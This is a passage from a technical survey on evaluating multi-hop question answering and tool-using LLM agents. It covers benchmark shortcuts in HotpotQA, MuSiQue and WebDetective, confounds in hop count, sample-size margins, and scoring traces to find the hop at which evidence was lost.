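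OpenAI's o4-mini still solved only 14% of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour and none with 12. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 pieces of each colour, mostly on different moves. The usual mistake was to add or drop a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. Taking a majority vote at each move helped little on the hardest moves, because the model kept making the same mistake.

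Working in isolation also prevents recovery, because once a wrong board goes into the next call, the model has no earlier board to compare it with. The LEAD method tries to catch errors before this happens. It samples the next move several times. If the answers differ, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current board and from the one before it, and the disputed move is decided by vote. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of the 12-piece puzzles and 76% of the 13-piece ones.

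GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. A history of correct steps can therefore make the next step more reliable, which is the opposite of self-conditioning. For o4-mini on 13-piece puzzles, success fell from 76% to zero when the vote didn't combine different starting points.

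An agent on a chained question normally keeps its history, so it can detect a mistake more easily than a model given one board at a time. But if it consistently misreads a certain kind of table, repeating the question won't help.

### What each cause predicts

The causes leave different patterns in the data, provided that one compares hops in questions of similar difficulty.

| Cause | Expected pattern |
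|---|---|
| Constant chance of error | After correct hops, the next hop fails equally often at every position |
| Longer context | Errors become more common as text builds up, even after correct hops, and irrelevant text has the same effect at an early hop |
| Self-conditioning | Errors become more common after a mistake, but not in runs without one |
| More values to keep track of | The agent mixes up values more often as similar ones build up, and restating them helps |
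| Hard hops | The model fails at the same hops again and again, wherever they come in the chain |
| Needless hops | Failed runs contain irrelevant lookups before the required ones |

Self-conditioning is the least likely explanation for the fall in accuracy in agents that reason before each call. It occurs only after a mistake, and the Qwen3 models did not show it when they reasoned first. But that evidence comes from one family of models on one task without tools, and mistakes may still make recovery harder in other ways.

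Trouble keeping track of values is the explanation with the most direct evidence. GPT-5 lost values in FuncBenchGen, and gpt-oss-120b mixed them up in the MD5 test, although both models reason before they act. Hard hops are also a plausible cause. A few moves caused most of the failures in the puzzle test, even though the moves of a puzzle are far more alike than the lookups in a real question. The models in the puzzle test were also reasoning models, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting.

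Longer context probably matters more for search agents than the running-sum experiment suggests. The large models in that experiment handled 100 turns, but each turn contained only one word and one number, whereas a single search can return several long passages. Yadav and colleagues tested only reasoning models, which still made needless hops, so reasoning doesn't prevent such hops and may encourage them.

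## Writing questions that really need every hop

A curve of accuracy against hop count is reliable only if the questions need as many lookups as they are labeled with. If agents can answer many "four-hop" questions in two lookups, the curve looks flatter than it should, and readers can't detect this from the scores alone.

One MuSiQue question asks when Napoleon occupied a city, identified only as the place where a woman's mother died. The woman is identified only as the person who brought the Louis XVI style to court. The intended chain runs from Marie Antoinette to her mother, Maria Theresa, then to Vienna, and then to the answer, 1805. A model can skip a lookup if it can already name Marie Antoinette's mother. A biography of Marie Antoinette that mentions her mother's death in Vienna supplies two facts at once. If the agent's sources describe Napoleon occupying only one city, the mention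 of Napoleon's occupation is enough to find the answer.

Such shortcuts are easy to create by accident. In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions meant to need three to seven Wikipedia searches. The same model then tried each question four times. It reached the intended answer at least once on 71% of the questions, but only 18% also needed as many searches as planned. When the model compared the plans with the actual searches, it attributed 35% of the too-easy questions to facts that shared a document, 31% to overly specific wording, 21% to a single query that found several of the documents, and the rest to superficial complexity.

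### From HotpotQA to MuSiQue

Researchers found that the first widely used multi-hop question sets also contain some questions that can be answered without every hop. Crowd workers wrote the questions in *HotpotQA* (2018), and its standard reading test supplies ten paragraphs, two that are necessary and eight distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. A reader is supposed to find the reserve first to identify the animal, but can skip that step because only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, the bonobo, and it gives the former name.

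Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, examined 100 HotpotQA questions in which one article should lead to the other. Only 27 needed both hops. Another 35 had distractors too weak to compete with the right paragraph, 26 contained more clues than a reader needed, 8 were simple one-hop questions, and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) reports a similar problem in 26 of 50 questions.

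The shortcuts raised scores considerably. Min and colleagues built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information from two of them. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, while the best published system scored about 70. Harder distractors lowered its score to 47, but retraining on similar distractors raised it to 60.

Some of these questions become harder when an agent has to search all of Wikipedia. One asks which government position an actress held. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position, but Wikipedia includes many who did. But a larger collection doesn't help with the 26 questions that contain unnecessary clues, because part of each question is still enough to identify the answer.

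*MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) explains why shortcuts distort scores more on longer questions. If each hop succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing all k hops is p^k, which shrinks as k grows. The chance r of answering the last part of the question without the earlier answers stays the same. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the shortcut succeeds more often than the full chain from seven hops onwards. A good multi-hop question therefore needs an r well below p^k.

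To write questions that need every hop, Trivedi and colleagues joined existing one-hop questions and tested each connection. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it can be joined with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before joining such a pair, the researchers deleted the name from the second question and gave the question to trained models with ten paragraphs, one of which contained the answer. If the models could still find the answer, the researchers discarded the question. They also discarded first questions that models could answer without any paragraphs. Of the second questions, 26.5% passed these tests, compared with 74.5% of the first questions.

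The researchers then linked the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops, and crowd workers wrote the final wording. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, including distractors that resembled the necessary ones. A model that could use only one paragraph scored 32 on MuSiQue, compared with 65 on HotpotQA. Without the test of each connection, it would have scored 59 on MuSiQue.

Shortcuts may still affect how MuSiQue scores change with question length. A model that answered the parts one at a time scored 57.9 on two-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions, while a model that read everything at once scored about 42 at every length. A shortcut with a constant r would produce flat scores like these, though Trivedi and colleagues did not test that explanation. When they repeated their connection test with models trained on the finished dataset, 21% of the second questions failed.

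### Narrating the path, describing the target, or neither

MuSiQue questions still tell the agent which relations to follow. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether agents could work out the relations themselves. They illustrate the difference with questions whose answer is Graham Cornes, father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes.

| Type of question | Example | What the agent must do |
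|---|---|---|
| Narrates the path | Who is the husband of the stepmother of Kane Cornes's brother? | Follow the stated relations in order |
| Describes the target | Which former footballer presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Find someone who fits every clue |
| Does neither | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | Find a route as well as the facts |

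A question that spells out each lookup gives the agent the plan, so it mainly tests whether the agent can carry it out. Some question sets leave some of the steps unstated. For example, *ConRAG* (2026) describes questions in 2WikiMultihopQA that ask for someone's paternal grandfather without mentioning the father, whom the agent has to find first.

Questions that describe the target often have a different shortcut, because one distinctive clue can identify the answer. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes such clues less distinctive, for example by replacing "1863" with "the second half of the nineteenth century". It also chooses obscure subjects and takes facts from different sources. Removing these and other safeguards step by step raised a test agent's accuracy from 64% to 92% and cut its average number of searches from 92 to 31. But vaguer clues can fit more than one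 answer. In a manual check of draft questions that the test agent could not solve, only 72% had a unique answer, and rewriting raised this to 90%.

### How WebDetective removes the shortcuts

Song and colleagues' benchmark, WebDetective, uses questions that neither narrate the path nor describe the target. They build each one as follows:

1. Take a simple question that links two Wikipedia pages, such as who Kane Cornes's father is.
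2. Remove the direct link between the two pages.
3. Find the shortest remaining route. In this example, Kane's page leads to his brother Chad, Chad's page to his stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's page to her husband, Graham.
4. Copy the sentence that contains each link. Together, these sentences are the gold evidence.
5. Give the question to a strong model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Keep it only if the model fails without evidence, succeeds with all the sentences, and fails when any one of them is missing.
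6. Have people check that the evidence leads logically to the answer and that the wording contains no hints.

The last step matters because many routes between two pages have nothing to do with the question. Two researchers reviewed about 450 questions that had passed the model's checks and kept only 200. Even the Kane Cornes example has a small gap in its logic. A brother's stepmother's husband is usually one's father, but the brothers could be half-brothers, or the stepmother could have remarried.

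Removing one sentence at a time shows that each is necessary when the others are the only evidence. It doesn't show that the same fact is absent from the rest of Wikipedia. Song and colleagues therefore run the agents in a controlled copy of Wikipedia that hides each person or thing on the route until the agent opens the page before it:

v_i is discoverable ⇔ the agent has visited page(v_(i−1)),

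where v_i is the i-th item after the starting point. The agent cannot find Nicole through a search until it has opened Chad's page, and cannot find Graham until it has opened Nicole's. It therefore has to open the pages in order, unless it remembers some of the facts.

One of the paper's examples, which asks which compilation album contains a certain Belle and Sebastian song, is hard to reconcile with this rule. The intended route goes from the novel that inspired the song's title to a single, then to the album. Song and colleagues write that an agent could instead find the album on the band's discography page. But the rule should hide the album's name until the agent opens the single's page, so either some mentions are not masked or this alternative route would not work.

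The masking also makes the task less natural. On ordinary Wikipedia, an agent could probably find Kane Cornes's father in one lookup. In the masked version, an agent that finds no father on Kane's page can't tell whether the fact is hidden or missing. Song and colleagues describe agents that found Chad but didn't open his page because they had concluded the answer was unavailable. Some of these failures may reflect a reasonable belief about how Wikipedia works.

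### What the scores measure

Song and colleagues tested 25 models and scored their knowledge separately from their answers. A model had "sufficient knowledge" if it had visited the pages with the evidence or could supply the missing facts from memory. They tested its memory by having it complete short statements, such as one naming Kane Cornes's brother. They also gave credit for other routes if a judging model could answer from the pages the agent had visited.

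o3-Pro had the highest accuracy, at 56.0%. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge on 79.0% of questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. The table shows these two models and five others. The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from its published scores.

| Model | Correct answers | Sufficient knowledge | Correct with sufficient knowledge | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 71.0% | 83 of 142 (58%) | 29 of 58 (50%) |
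| o3 | 53.5% | 70.0% | 83 of 140 (59%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 79.0% | 88 of 158 (56%) | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 74.0% | 84 of 148 (57%) | 17 of 52 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 74.0% | 75 of 148 (51%) | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.0% | 16.0% | 11 of 32 (34%) | 37 of 168 (22%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.5% | 72.5% | 41 of 145 (28%) | 2 of 55 (4%) |

GPT-5 failed on 70 questions for which it had sufficient knowledge. Song and colleagues conclude that combining facts is a bigger obstacle than finding them. That is plausible, but the 70 failures don't all show an agent misusing evidence in its context. A model may name Kane Cornes's brother correctly when asked directly, yet never use the brother as a step toward finding the father. In that case, the agent's plan lacks a necessary step, and the evidence may never have reached its context.

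The four most accurate models did almost equally well when they had sufficient knowledge. o3-Pro came out ahead mainly because it also correctly answered half of the questions where it lacked that knowledge. It may have remembered some of these 29 answers, guessed them, or found routes that the scoring missed. Song and colleagues attribute 14 of them to an efficient mix of search and memory. o3-Pro's lead is also uncertain, since each model's score has a margin of error of about seven points.

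Song and colleagues also gave each model only the useful evidence it had found, without the rest of its trace. GPT-5 failed more often because of clutter in its original context (33%) than because it could not answer from the clean evidence (18%). Across all models, though, failure to answer from the clean evidence was more common, by about ten percentage points on average.

WebDetective does not report results by hop count in its main text or appendix, so it does not show how accuracy changes as questions need more hops. The main text gives a range of two to four hops per question, but the appendix gives two to six, with 55% of questions at two hops, 31% at three and 14% at four or more. The appendix also reports a mean of 2.85 hops, which would require almost all the questions in the group with four or more to have six. That group contains only about 28 questions, so the score of a model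 that answered half of them correctly would have a margin of error of nearly 19 percentage points.

WebDetective also doesn't show how much harder the questions are without hints, because Song and colleagues report no results for the same questions with the path spelled out. Low scores could come from the length of the chains, the need to find a route, or the unusual gaps in the pages.

### Memory and other limits

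The check that a model fails without evidence used only Qwen3-235B-A22B, and another model may remember more. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 36.7% of 3,869 benchmark questions without searching, while Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%. Song and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have learned facts that were obscure when the questions were written.

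Models can answer some questions from memory even when people designed those questions to need long searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without tools and with four attempts at each question, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. To address this, the paper introduces 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on these without tools, but newer models will be able to answer them from memory as they learn the facts.

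Using several models for the check also helps. *RECON* (2026) tested three models from two companies on 1,604 questions without the documents and removed the 190 that more than one model answered correctly. This still leaves questions that only one model has memorized, so it is safest to repeat the check with each model under test. The check should also cover the intermediate answers, since a model may have memorized part of the chain but not the final answer.

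Publishing a benchmark can create a shortcut for agents that search the live web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that find the passage the question was based on, or even a published answer, and so need only one lookup instead of the whole chain. WebDetective avoids this by using a closed copy of Wikipedia.

The agents in WebDetective could make up to 40 tool calls and keep at most 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in their context. The token limit could lower the scores of agents that read many long pages. Claude Opus 4.1's scores levelled off at around 32,000 tokens, but Song and colleagues report no such test for the other models in their main comparison.

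### Assigning the hop count when there are several routes

The shortest route that the sources allow should determine the hop count, whether or not the question's author intended it. Deng and colleagues define a similar minimum for the number of searches:

Q* = min over P of Q(P).

Here P is any set of the question's clues that identifies the answer, and Q(P) is the fewest searches that can confirm those clues. The agent may use only names and values that appear in the question or in earlier results. If one search can confirm enough clues to identify the answer, Q* is 1, however long the intended chain is.

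Q(P) can't be lower than the number of searches needed to collect the evidence if the agent already knew what to search for, or lower than the dependency depth, counted in searches rather than links. Q* excludes steps that need no search, such as working out a weekday, so the hop count is Q* plus those steps.

Deng and colleagues' definition assumes an agent that remembers nothing about the question. This is sensible, because otherwise the same question would have a different hop count for each model. If a model remembers the answer, the question keeps its hop count but is unsuitable for testing that model.

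Writing down what counts as a hop also helps. *VistaHop* (2026) counts a step only if it adds a person, fact, relation or conclusion that a later step or the answer needs. Rewording a query or opening a page doesn't count by itself, and repeated attempts to find the same evidence count once. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) counts only the hops that the question's wording forces an agent to make. That rule suits questions that describe the path, but it would not work for WebDetective, where the masked pages create the extra hops.

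A question built from a path in a database may need fewer lookups than the path has hops. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) examined PathQuestion, a set of questions based on paths through a network of facts. Of its three-hop paths, 48% return to a person or thing they have already visited. For example, a path might go from a man to his son, back to the man, and then to the man's nationality, which an agent could look up in one step. PathQuestion also uses only part of a larger network, and restoring the rest added new routes and, for some questions, new correct answers.

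No one can list every possible route through a large collection, but test runs can reveal short ones. Xu and colleagues run an agent several times and use the smallest number of searches in any correct run. If the evidence in that run supports the answer, the question needs no more searches than that, though longer runs can't rule out a shorter route.

A short run doesn't count as proof if the agent relied on memory. Deng and colleagues flag runs in which the agent names the right answer before any tool has returned it. They also record when the answer first appears, because an agent may keep searching long after finding it. On one set of questions, successful runs averaged 50 searches, but the answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds.

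If a test run shows a valid shorter route, the question writer can lower the hop count, hide the page that allows the shortcut, or drop the question. An agent that takes a longer valid route should still get full credit.

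## Grouping questions by hop count without mixing in other difficulties

A correct hop count gives the number of lookups a question needs, but not how hard each lookup is. Two 2026 papers argue that hop count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. If they are right, differences in failure rate between questions with different hop counts may have little to do with chaining.

### Two objections to hop count

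For *SciExplore*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 39 questions that require two to six hops through scientific databases such as PubChem, which covers chemical compounds. The experts replaced the name of a target, such as a protein, with a description, then replaced the names in that description with further descriptions. Tang and colleagues report that accuracy did not consistently fall as hops were added, and conclude that hop count does not correlate with difficulty.

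The table pools their 13 AI systems. The number of questions in each group follows from the published percentages.

| Hops | Questions | AI systems | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27% | 67% |
| 3 | 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 4 | 8 | 13% | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 20% | 38% |
| 6 | 4 | 17% | 25% |

The systems answered about 27% of the two- and three-hop questions correctly and 17% of the longer ones. With so few questions, both this drop and the lack of a steady decline could easily be chance. Only four questions have six hops, so a single one changes a system's score for that group by 25 points. Tang and colleagues ran the benchmark four times and found little variation, which shows that the systems' answers were stable but not that these four are a good sample of six-hop questions.

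Two features of the test could also hide an effect of the number of hops. Seven of the 13 systems had no search tools, so they made no lookups. The annotators kept only questions that people could not solve within ten minutes using a search engine. A two-hop question passes that filter only if something else makes it hard, while a six-hop question may pass because of its length.

Tang and colleagues suggest that hop count matters less for AI systems because they guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation. One question describes two compounds, a biological pathway, and a reaction, and asks for the length of the mouse enzyme that catalyses the reaction. A model identified the enzyme from the reaction and one compound's formula, and only had to confirm its length. The model therefore needed fewer hops than intended, so the example doesn't show that extra hops are easy.

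Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a more theoretical objection in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, which distinguishes the number of steps from the number of possibilities to search at each step. Their example of an easy chain is finding the profession of the grandfather of the husband of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Each step leads to one person or fact, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Finding a paper that cites one work and disagrees with another takes fewer steps, but an agent may have to read hundreds of candidates. They conclude that two hops through an unlimited space may be intractable, even though ten hops with one option each are trivial.

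Their mathematical model shows how large this effect can be. An agent that can check T of N equally likely candidates finds a single target with probability T/N. If it can check 100 of 1,000 candidates at each of two hops, it finds both targets only 1% of the time. An agent that faces one candidate per hop and handles each hop correctly 99% of the time completes all ten hops of a longer question about 90% of the time.

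But the ten-hop chain is easy only if each hop is almost perfectly reliable. Wu, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that errors compound over a long chain, but they attribute failure to the ambiguity that makes each step unreliable rather than to the number of steps. Success depends on both the reliability of each step and the number of steps, so their argument is really against assuming that hops are equally hard in every question.

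Their experiments test the size of the search space, not the number of hops. Agents had to find an item, such as an AI model published by Google, whose name had a given MD5 hash. Search engines can't look up names by their hashes, so the agents had to list the candidates and check each one. When tasks had seven such lists, GPT-5 solved 47.5% of them at least once in four attempts. This is good evidence that a task can be hard without a long chain.

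The type of question can also matter more than its length. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked small models history questions that required combining several dates from memory. When questions involved four dates, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of those asking which events came after a given one and 92.9% of those asking it to put events in order, although it had already given every date correctly when asked separately. The two groups contained only 13 and 14 questions, respectively. The dates also don't depend on one another, so the results compare question types rather than chains.

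Other evidence suggests that hop count does matter. *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 model configurations with public search engines on 200 financial questions that required one to six hops. Every configuration scored lower at six hops than at one. The best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with thinking on, fell from 81.3% to 31.1%.

Given these objections, hop count can't be used to compare the difficulty of unlike questions, such as four-hop finance questions and two-hop chemistry questions, but it could still be used to measure how an extra hop affects otherwise similar questions. Instead of using hop count, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) estimates difficulty from models' responses. These estimates are useful for selecting questions, but they can't explain why accuracy falls, because models will do badly on questions chosen for being hard for them.

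### What else changes with hop count

Six other sources of difficulty often change along with the number of hops.

| Source of difficulty | How to hold it fixed | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Options at each hop | Use the same kinds of lookup at every length | Plausible candidates at each hop |
| Obscure people or things | Use the same ones at every length | Number of documents that mention each one |
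| Tools on offer | Give every question the same list | Numbers of tools and distractors |
| Context length | Add irrelevant text to shorter runs | Amount of text before each hop |
| Type of source | Use the same mix of databases and documents | Source needed for each hop |
| Answer format | Ask for the same kind of answer and score it the same way | Chance of guessing correctly, and any partial credit |

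It is usually better to record these other difficulties per hop than per question. In *FinHopper*, questions with five or six hops mention 2.7 times as many companies and other entities as those with one or two, but they have about 3.7 times as many hops, so they mention fewer entities per hop.

Test runs can help with counting the plausible answers at each hop. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 examine 400 successful runs and mark each clue for which the search results contained only one or two plausible answers. Comparisons of hop counts that use this method should also include failed runs, because successful runs probably underrepresent the hops with the most plausible answers.

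In ToolHop, Ye and colleagues provide one tool per hop, so questions with more hops also come with more tools, and no statistical adjustment can separate the two effects. Giving every question the same 20 tools would largely solve this, although a three-hop question would have 17 unneeded tools and a seven-hop question would have 13. The tools should also be equally hard to use. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) does this by building three-call chains from the same tools and difficulty levels as its single-call tasks. In one chain, for example, the agent makes three calculations, each using the previous result.

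Context length is harder to separate from hop count, because each lookup adds text. Adding irrelevant text to short runs shows how much harm the extra text alone does. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes by scoring calls twice, once with a correct history and once with the agent's own. Sinha and colleagues took a similar approach.

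A fixed limit on the number of calls or rounds can also penalise questions with more hops. *FinHopper* allows 42 rounds per question, so a one-hop question gets all 42 for its single hop, while a six-hop question gets only seven per hop. To avoid this, evaluators can raise the limit with the hop count or set it high enough that few runs reach it.

Scoring can change the shape of the curve too. If short questions have four answer options and long ones have none, guessing raises only the short questions' scores and makes the curve steeper. Partial credit can flatten it. *FinHopper* gives a wrong answer up to half a point for correct intermediate answers. On six-hop questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 earned 1.0 of a possible 100 points from correct final answers and 8.3 from partial credit, so a curve of final answers alone would fall further.

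### Testing a chain and its parts

A nested design avoids many of these problems by comparing each chain with its own parts. The MuSiQue question about Napoleon, for example, has four hops. Researchers can ask each link separately, with any earlier answer filled in, and also ask each shorter version of the chain:

| Hop | Link alone | Chain up to this hop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who brought the Louis XVI style to court? | The same question |
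| 2 | Who was Marie Antoinette's mother? | Who was the mother of the woman who brought the Louis XVI style to court? |
| 3 | In which city did Maria Theresa die? | In which city did that woman's mother die? |
| 4 | When did Napoleon occupy Vienna? | When did Napoleon occupy the city where that woman's mother died? |

In the last two rows, "that woman" is short for the full description, which the agent would receive. The seven different questions should run in separate sessions so that the agent can't reuse an answer, and they should all use the same tools and scoring. Each version of the chain also needs the usual checks for shortcuts.

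Suppose that over many such chains, an agent answers the four hops correctly 95%, 90%, 92% and 88% of the time. If the hops succeed independently, it should answer 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.88 = 69% of the full questions correctly. If it actually answers 55%, chaining has lowered accuracy by another 14 points.

The shorter versions help to show where this loss occurs. The table gives two invented patterns that end at the same score.

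| Hops in chain | Predicted | Gradual loss | Loss at the last hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 85% |
| 3 | 79% | 67% | 78% |
| 4 | 69% | 55% | 55% |

In the first pattern, each added hop lowers accuracy more than predicted from its link alone. *h1* (2025) models this kind of loss by separating single-step reliability from reliability that depends on chain length. In the second pattern, the agent does almost as well as predicted until the fourth hop, so the problem may be in using the city's name to find the date.

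The prediction of 69% also assumes that failures on different links are unrelated. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example with ten components that are each 90% accurate. Overall accuracy is 35% if their failures are unrelated, but 90% if they all fail on the same 10% of problems. In the four-link example, the score could be as high as 88% if failures overlapped, and would be 65% if they never did, since the four failure rates add up to 35%. The observed 55% is ten points below this minimum, so at least ten points of the loss can't come from how failures overlap. Researchers can narrow the range of 65% to 88% by running each link several times and multiplying the success rates within each chain before averaging.

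Evaluators should not count a question as correct if any one of several attempts succeeds. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the example of a question with two parts that each succeed half the time. With two attempts, the agent solves each part at least once 75% of the time, so multiplying those rates gives a predicted success rate of 56% for the whole question. But the question counts as correct only if at least one attempt gets both parts right, which happens 44% of the time. The 12-point gap would look like a loss from chaining even though chaining did not make either part harder.

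### Studies that compare links with chains

*R-Horizon* (2025) comes close to this design, mainly with mathematics problems. It links existing problems by replacing a number in each later problem with a value calculated from the previous answer. For example, if the first answer is 12 and the second problem used 20, the new version replaces 20 with the first answer plus 8. A model must get every answer right to score. The paper compares the model's accuracy on the linked problems with the product of its success rates on the separate problems.

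The table shows results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The predictions are the single-problem scores raised to the fifth power.

| Model and year of problems | One problem | Five, predicted | Five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |

The extra loss was large on the 2025 problems but almost absent for Qwen3-235B on the 2024 ones, so linking five problems does not cause a fixed loss. Most of the growing number of errors came from solving the individual problems, and relatively few from passing on a result. Models also spent more of their reasoning on the early problems. *R-Horizon* cites an earlier test in which models did worse when given several unrelated problems together, so some of the loss may come from the amount of work rather than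 the links. Giving an agent four unrelated lookups in one session would test this.

These results may not carry over to agents that search. *R-Horizon* includes a web-search test, but many of the reasoning models it tested had lost the ability to call tools. Wan and colleagues used simulated web services and found that success rates on chained tasks were higher than expected from success rates on their parts, partly because the grading did not require every subtask.

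Yu and colleagues use a stricter version of the comparison. They keep a question only if the model answers every part correctly and gives each fact consistently when asked in several wordings. Checking each part only once would have let in many lucky answers, since the consistency test removed 15–44% of the questions that passed the simpler check. However, few long questions pass, because they have more parts to get right. For Qwen3-8B, only 11 of the questions with about eight facts were left, and these were probably easier than the ones removed.

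Grading errors can also make chaining seem to lower accuracy. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models solved the separate steps but failed the combined problem in 33–48% of its groups of mathematics problems. A review by GPT-5.5 attributed 22–29% of these cases to grading or formatting errors. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures and found such errors in 28%. An unexpected gap between accuracy on single links and accuracy on chains is therefore a reason to hand-check the answers marked wrong.

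### How many questions each group needs

Long chains are difficult to write, so the groups with the most hops are often the smallest. The 95% margin of error for a group is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the agent's accuracy on the group and n is the number of questions. For an agent with 50% accuracy, ToolHop's groups would have these margins:

| Hops | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
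| 3 | 428 | 5 points |
| 4 | 353 | 5 points |
| 5 | 136 | 8 points |
| 6 | 10 | 31 points |
| 7 | 68 | 12 points |

The six-hop group is too small to show anything useful, because a score of 50% could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Comparing two groups takes more questions than readers might expect from these margins. To distinguish 50% accuracy from 40%, researchers need about 385 questions in each group. With that many, a test has 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. Only ToolHop's three-hop group is that large. A comparison between its three- and seven-hop groups has 80% power only if the difference is at least about 18 points. Detecting a five-point difference, such as 50% against 45%, would take more than 1,500 questions per group.

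A nested design can need far fewer because it compares versions of the same chain. Suppose the agent answers only the shorter version correctly for 12% of chains, and only the longer version correctly for 2%. The difference is again ten points, but about 110 chains are enough to detect it with the same power. Because the seven questions from one chain are not independent, the margins of error should be based on the number of chains, not the total number of questions.

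Repeating runs on the same questions doesn't make up for having few questions. Wu, Lin and colleagues report that the standard deviation of their overall scores across repeated tests was only 0.7 to 1.8 points, and treat this as evidence that the main rankings are stable. But only 21 questions need six hops, and if each were scored as simply right or wrong, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 31.1% on them would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

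### How one average can reverse a comparison

An agent's overall score depends on how many questions the test has at each hop count. Suppose a test has 80 two-hop questions and 20 six-hop questions. Agent A answers 80% of the two-hop questions and 20% of the six-hop questions correctly, so it scores 68% overall. Agent B answers 70% and 50% correctly, so it scores 66%. If the test instead had 50 questions of each type, A would score 50% and B would score 60%.

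This happened in *FinHopper*, where half the questions have one or two hops:

| Hops | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | Kimi K2, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.3% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 34.8% | 53.2% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 48.2% |
| 6 | 9.3% | 38.0% |
| Average over questions | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Average over hop counts | 46.5% | 54.4% |

DeepSeek is slightly ahead when every question has equal weight, but Kimi is eight points ahead when every hop count has equal weight. The first average reflects the mix of questions the benchmark's creators happened to write. The second is more sensitive to chance because it gives the 21 six-hop questions as much influence as the 50 one-hop questions. Someone choosing an agent could instead weight the groups by how often their own questions need each number of hops. On these scores, DeepSeek would be the better choice for questions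 with up to three hops, and Kimi for longer ones.

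## Checking at which hop the evidence went missing

Comparing an agent's results on a full chain of lookups with its results on each lookup separately shows how much accuracy it loses, but not what went wrong in each run. To find that out, evaluators have to read the traces, which record every query, every result and every passage the agent opened.

### Scoring a trace

The scorer starts by marking the gold evidence for each hop, preferably down to the sentence or table row that states the fact. For each hop in each run, the scorer then answers three questions:

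- **Returned:** did a search result include the passage, even as a title or a short excerpt?
- **Opened:** did the text that states the fact enter the agent's context?
- **Used:** did the right intermediate answer appear in the next call, or in the final answer if this was the last hop?

Suppose an agent searches a collection of documents to find the weekday on which the inventor of the Hornsby oil engine was born, and answers "Friday". Its trace might look like this:

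| Hop | Gold evidence | Returned | Opened | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | Passage naming Herbert Akroyd Stuart | Yes | Yes | No, the next query was about Richard Hornsby |
| Birth date | Passage with Akroyd Stuart's birth date | No | No | No |
| Weekday | None needed | – | – | No, the agent converted Hornsby's birth date |

The run failed at the first hop, where the agent had the right name in its context but carried forward the wrong one. A scorer who only looked for missing passages would blame the second hop. The scorer should therefore record the first hop that failed and the stage at which it failed. Later hops in the same run reveal little, because the agent was already searching for the wrong thing. In a branching question, each branch can have its own first failure.

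If the search never returned the needed passage, the likely cause is a bad query or a weak search tool, and it takes further tests to tell which. If the search returned the passage but the agent didn't open it, the agent probably chose poorly among the results or stopped too early. If the agent opened the passage but didn't use it, the error was in reading or reasoning.

To see whether later hops are riskier, evaluators should divide the number of runs that first failed at each hop by the number that reached that hop without failing. Suppose that of 100 runs on four-hop questions, 20 first fail at the first hop, 16 at the second, 13 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The counts fall, but the risk is about 20% at every hop, because only 80, 64 and 51 runs reached the last three hops without failing.

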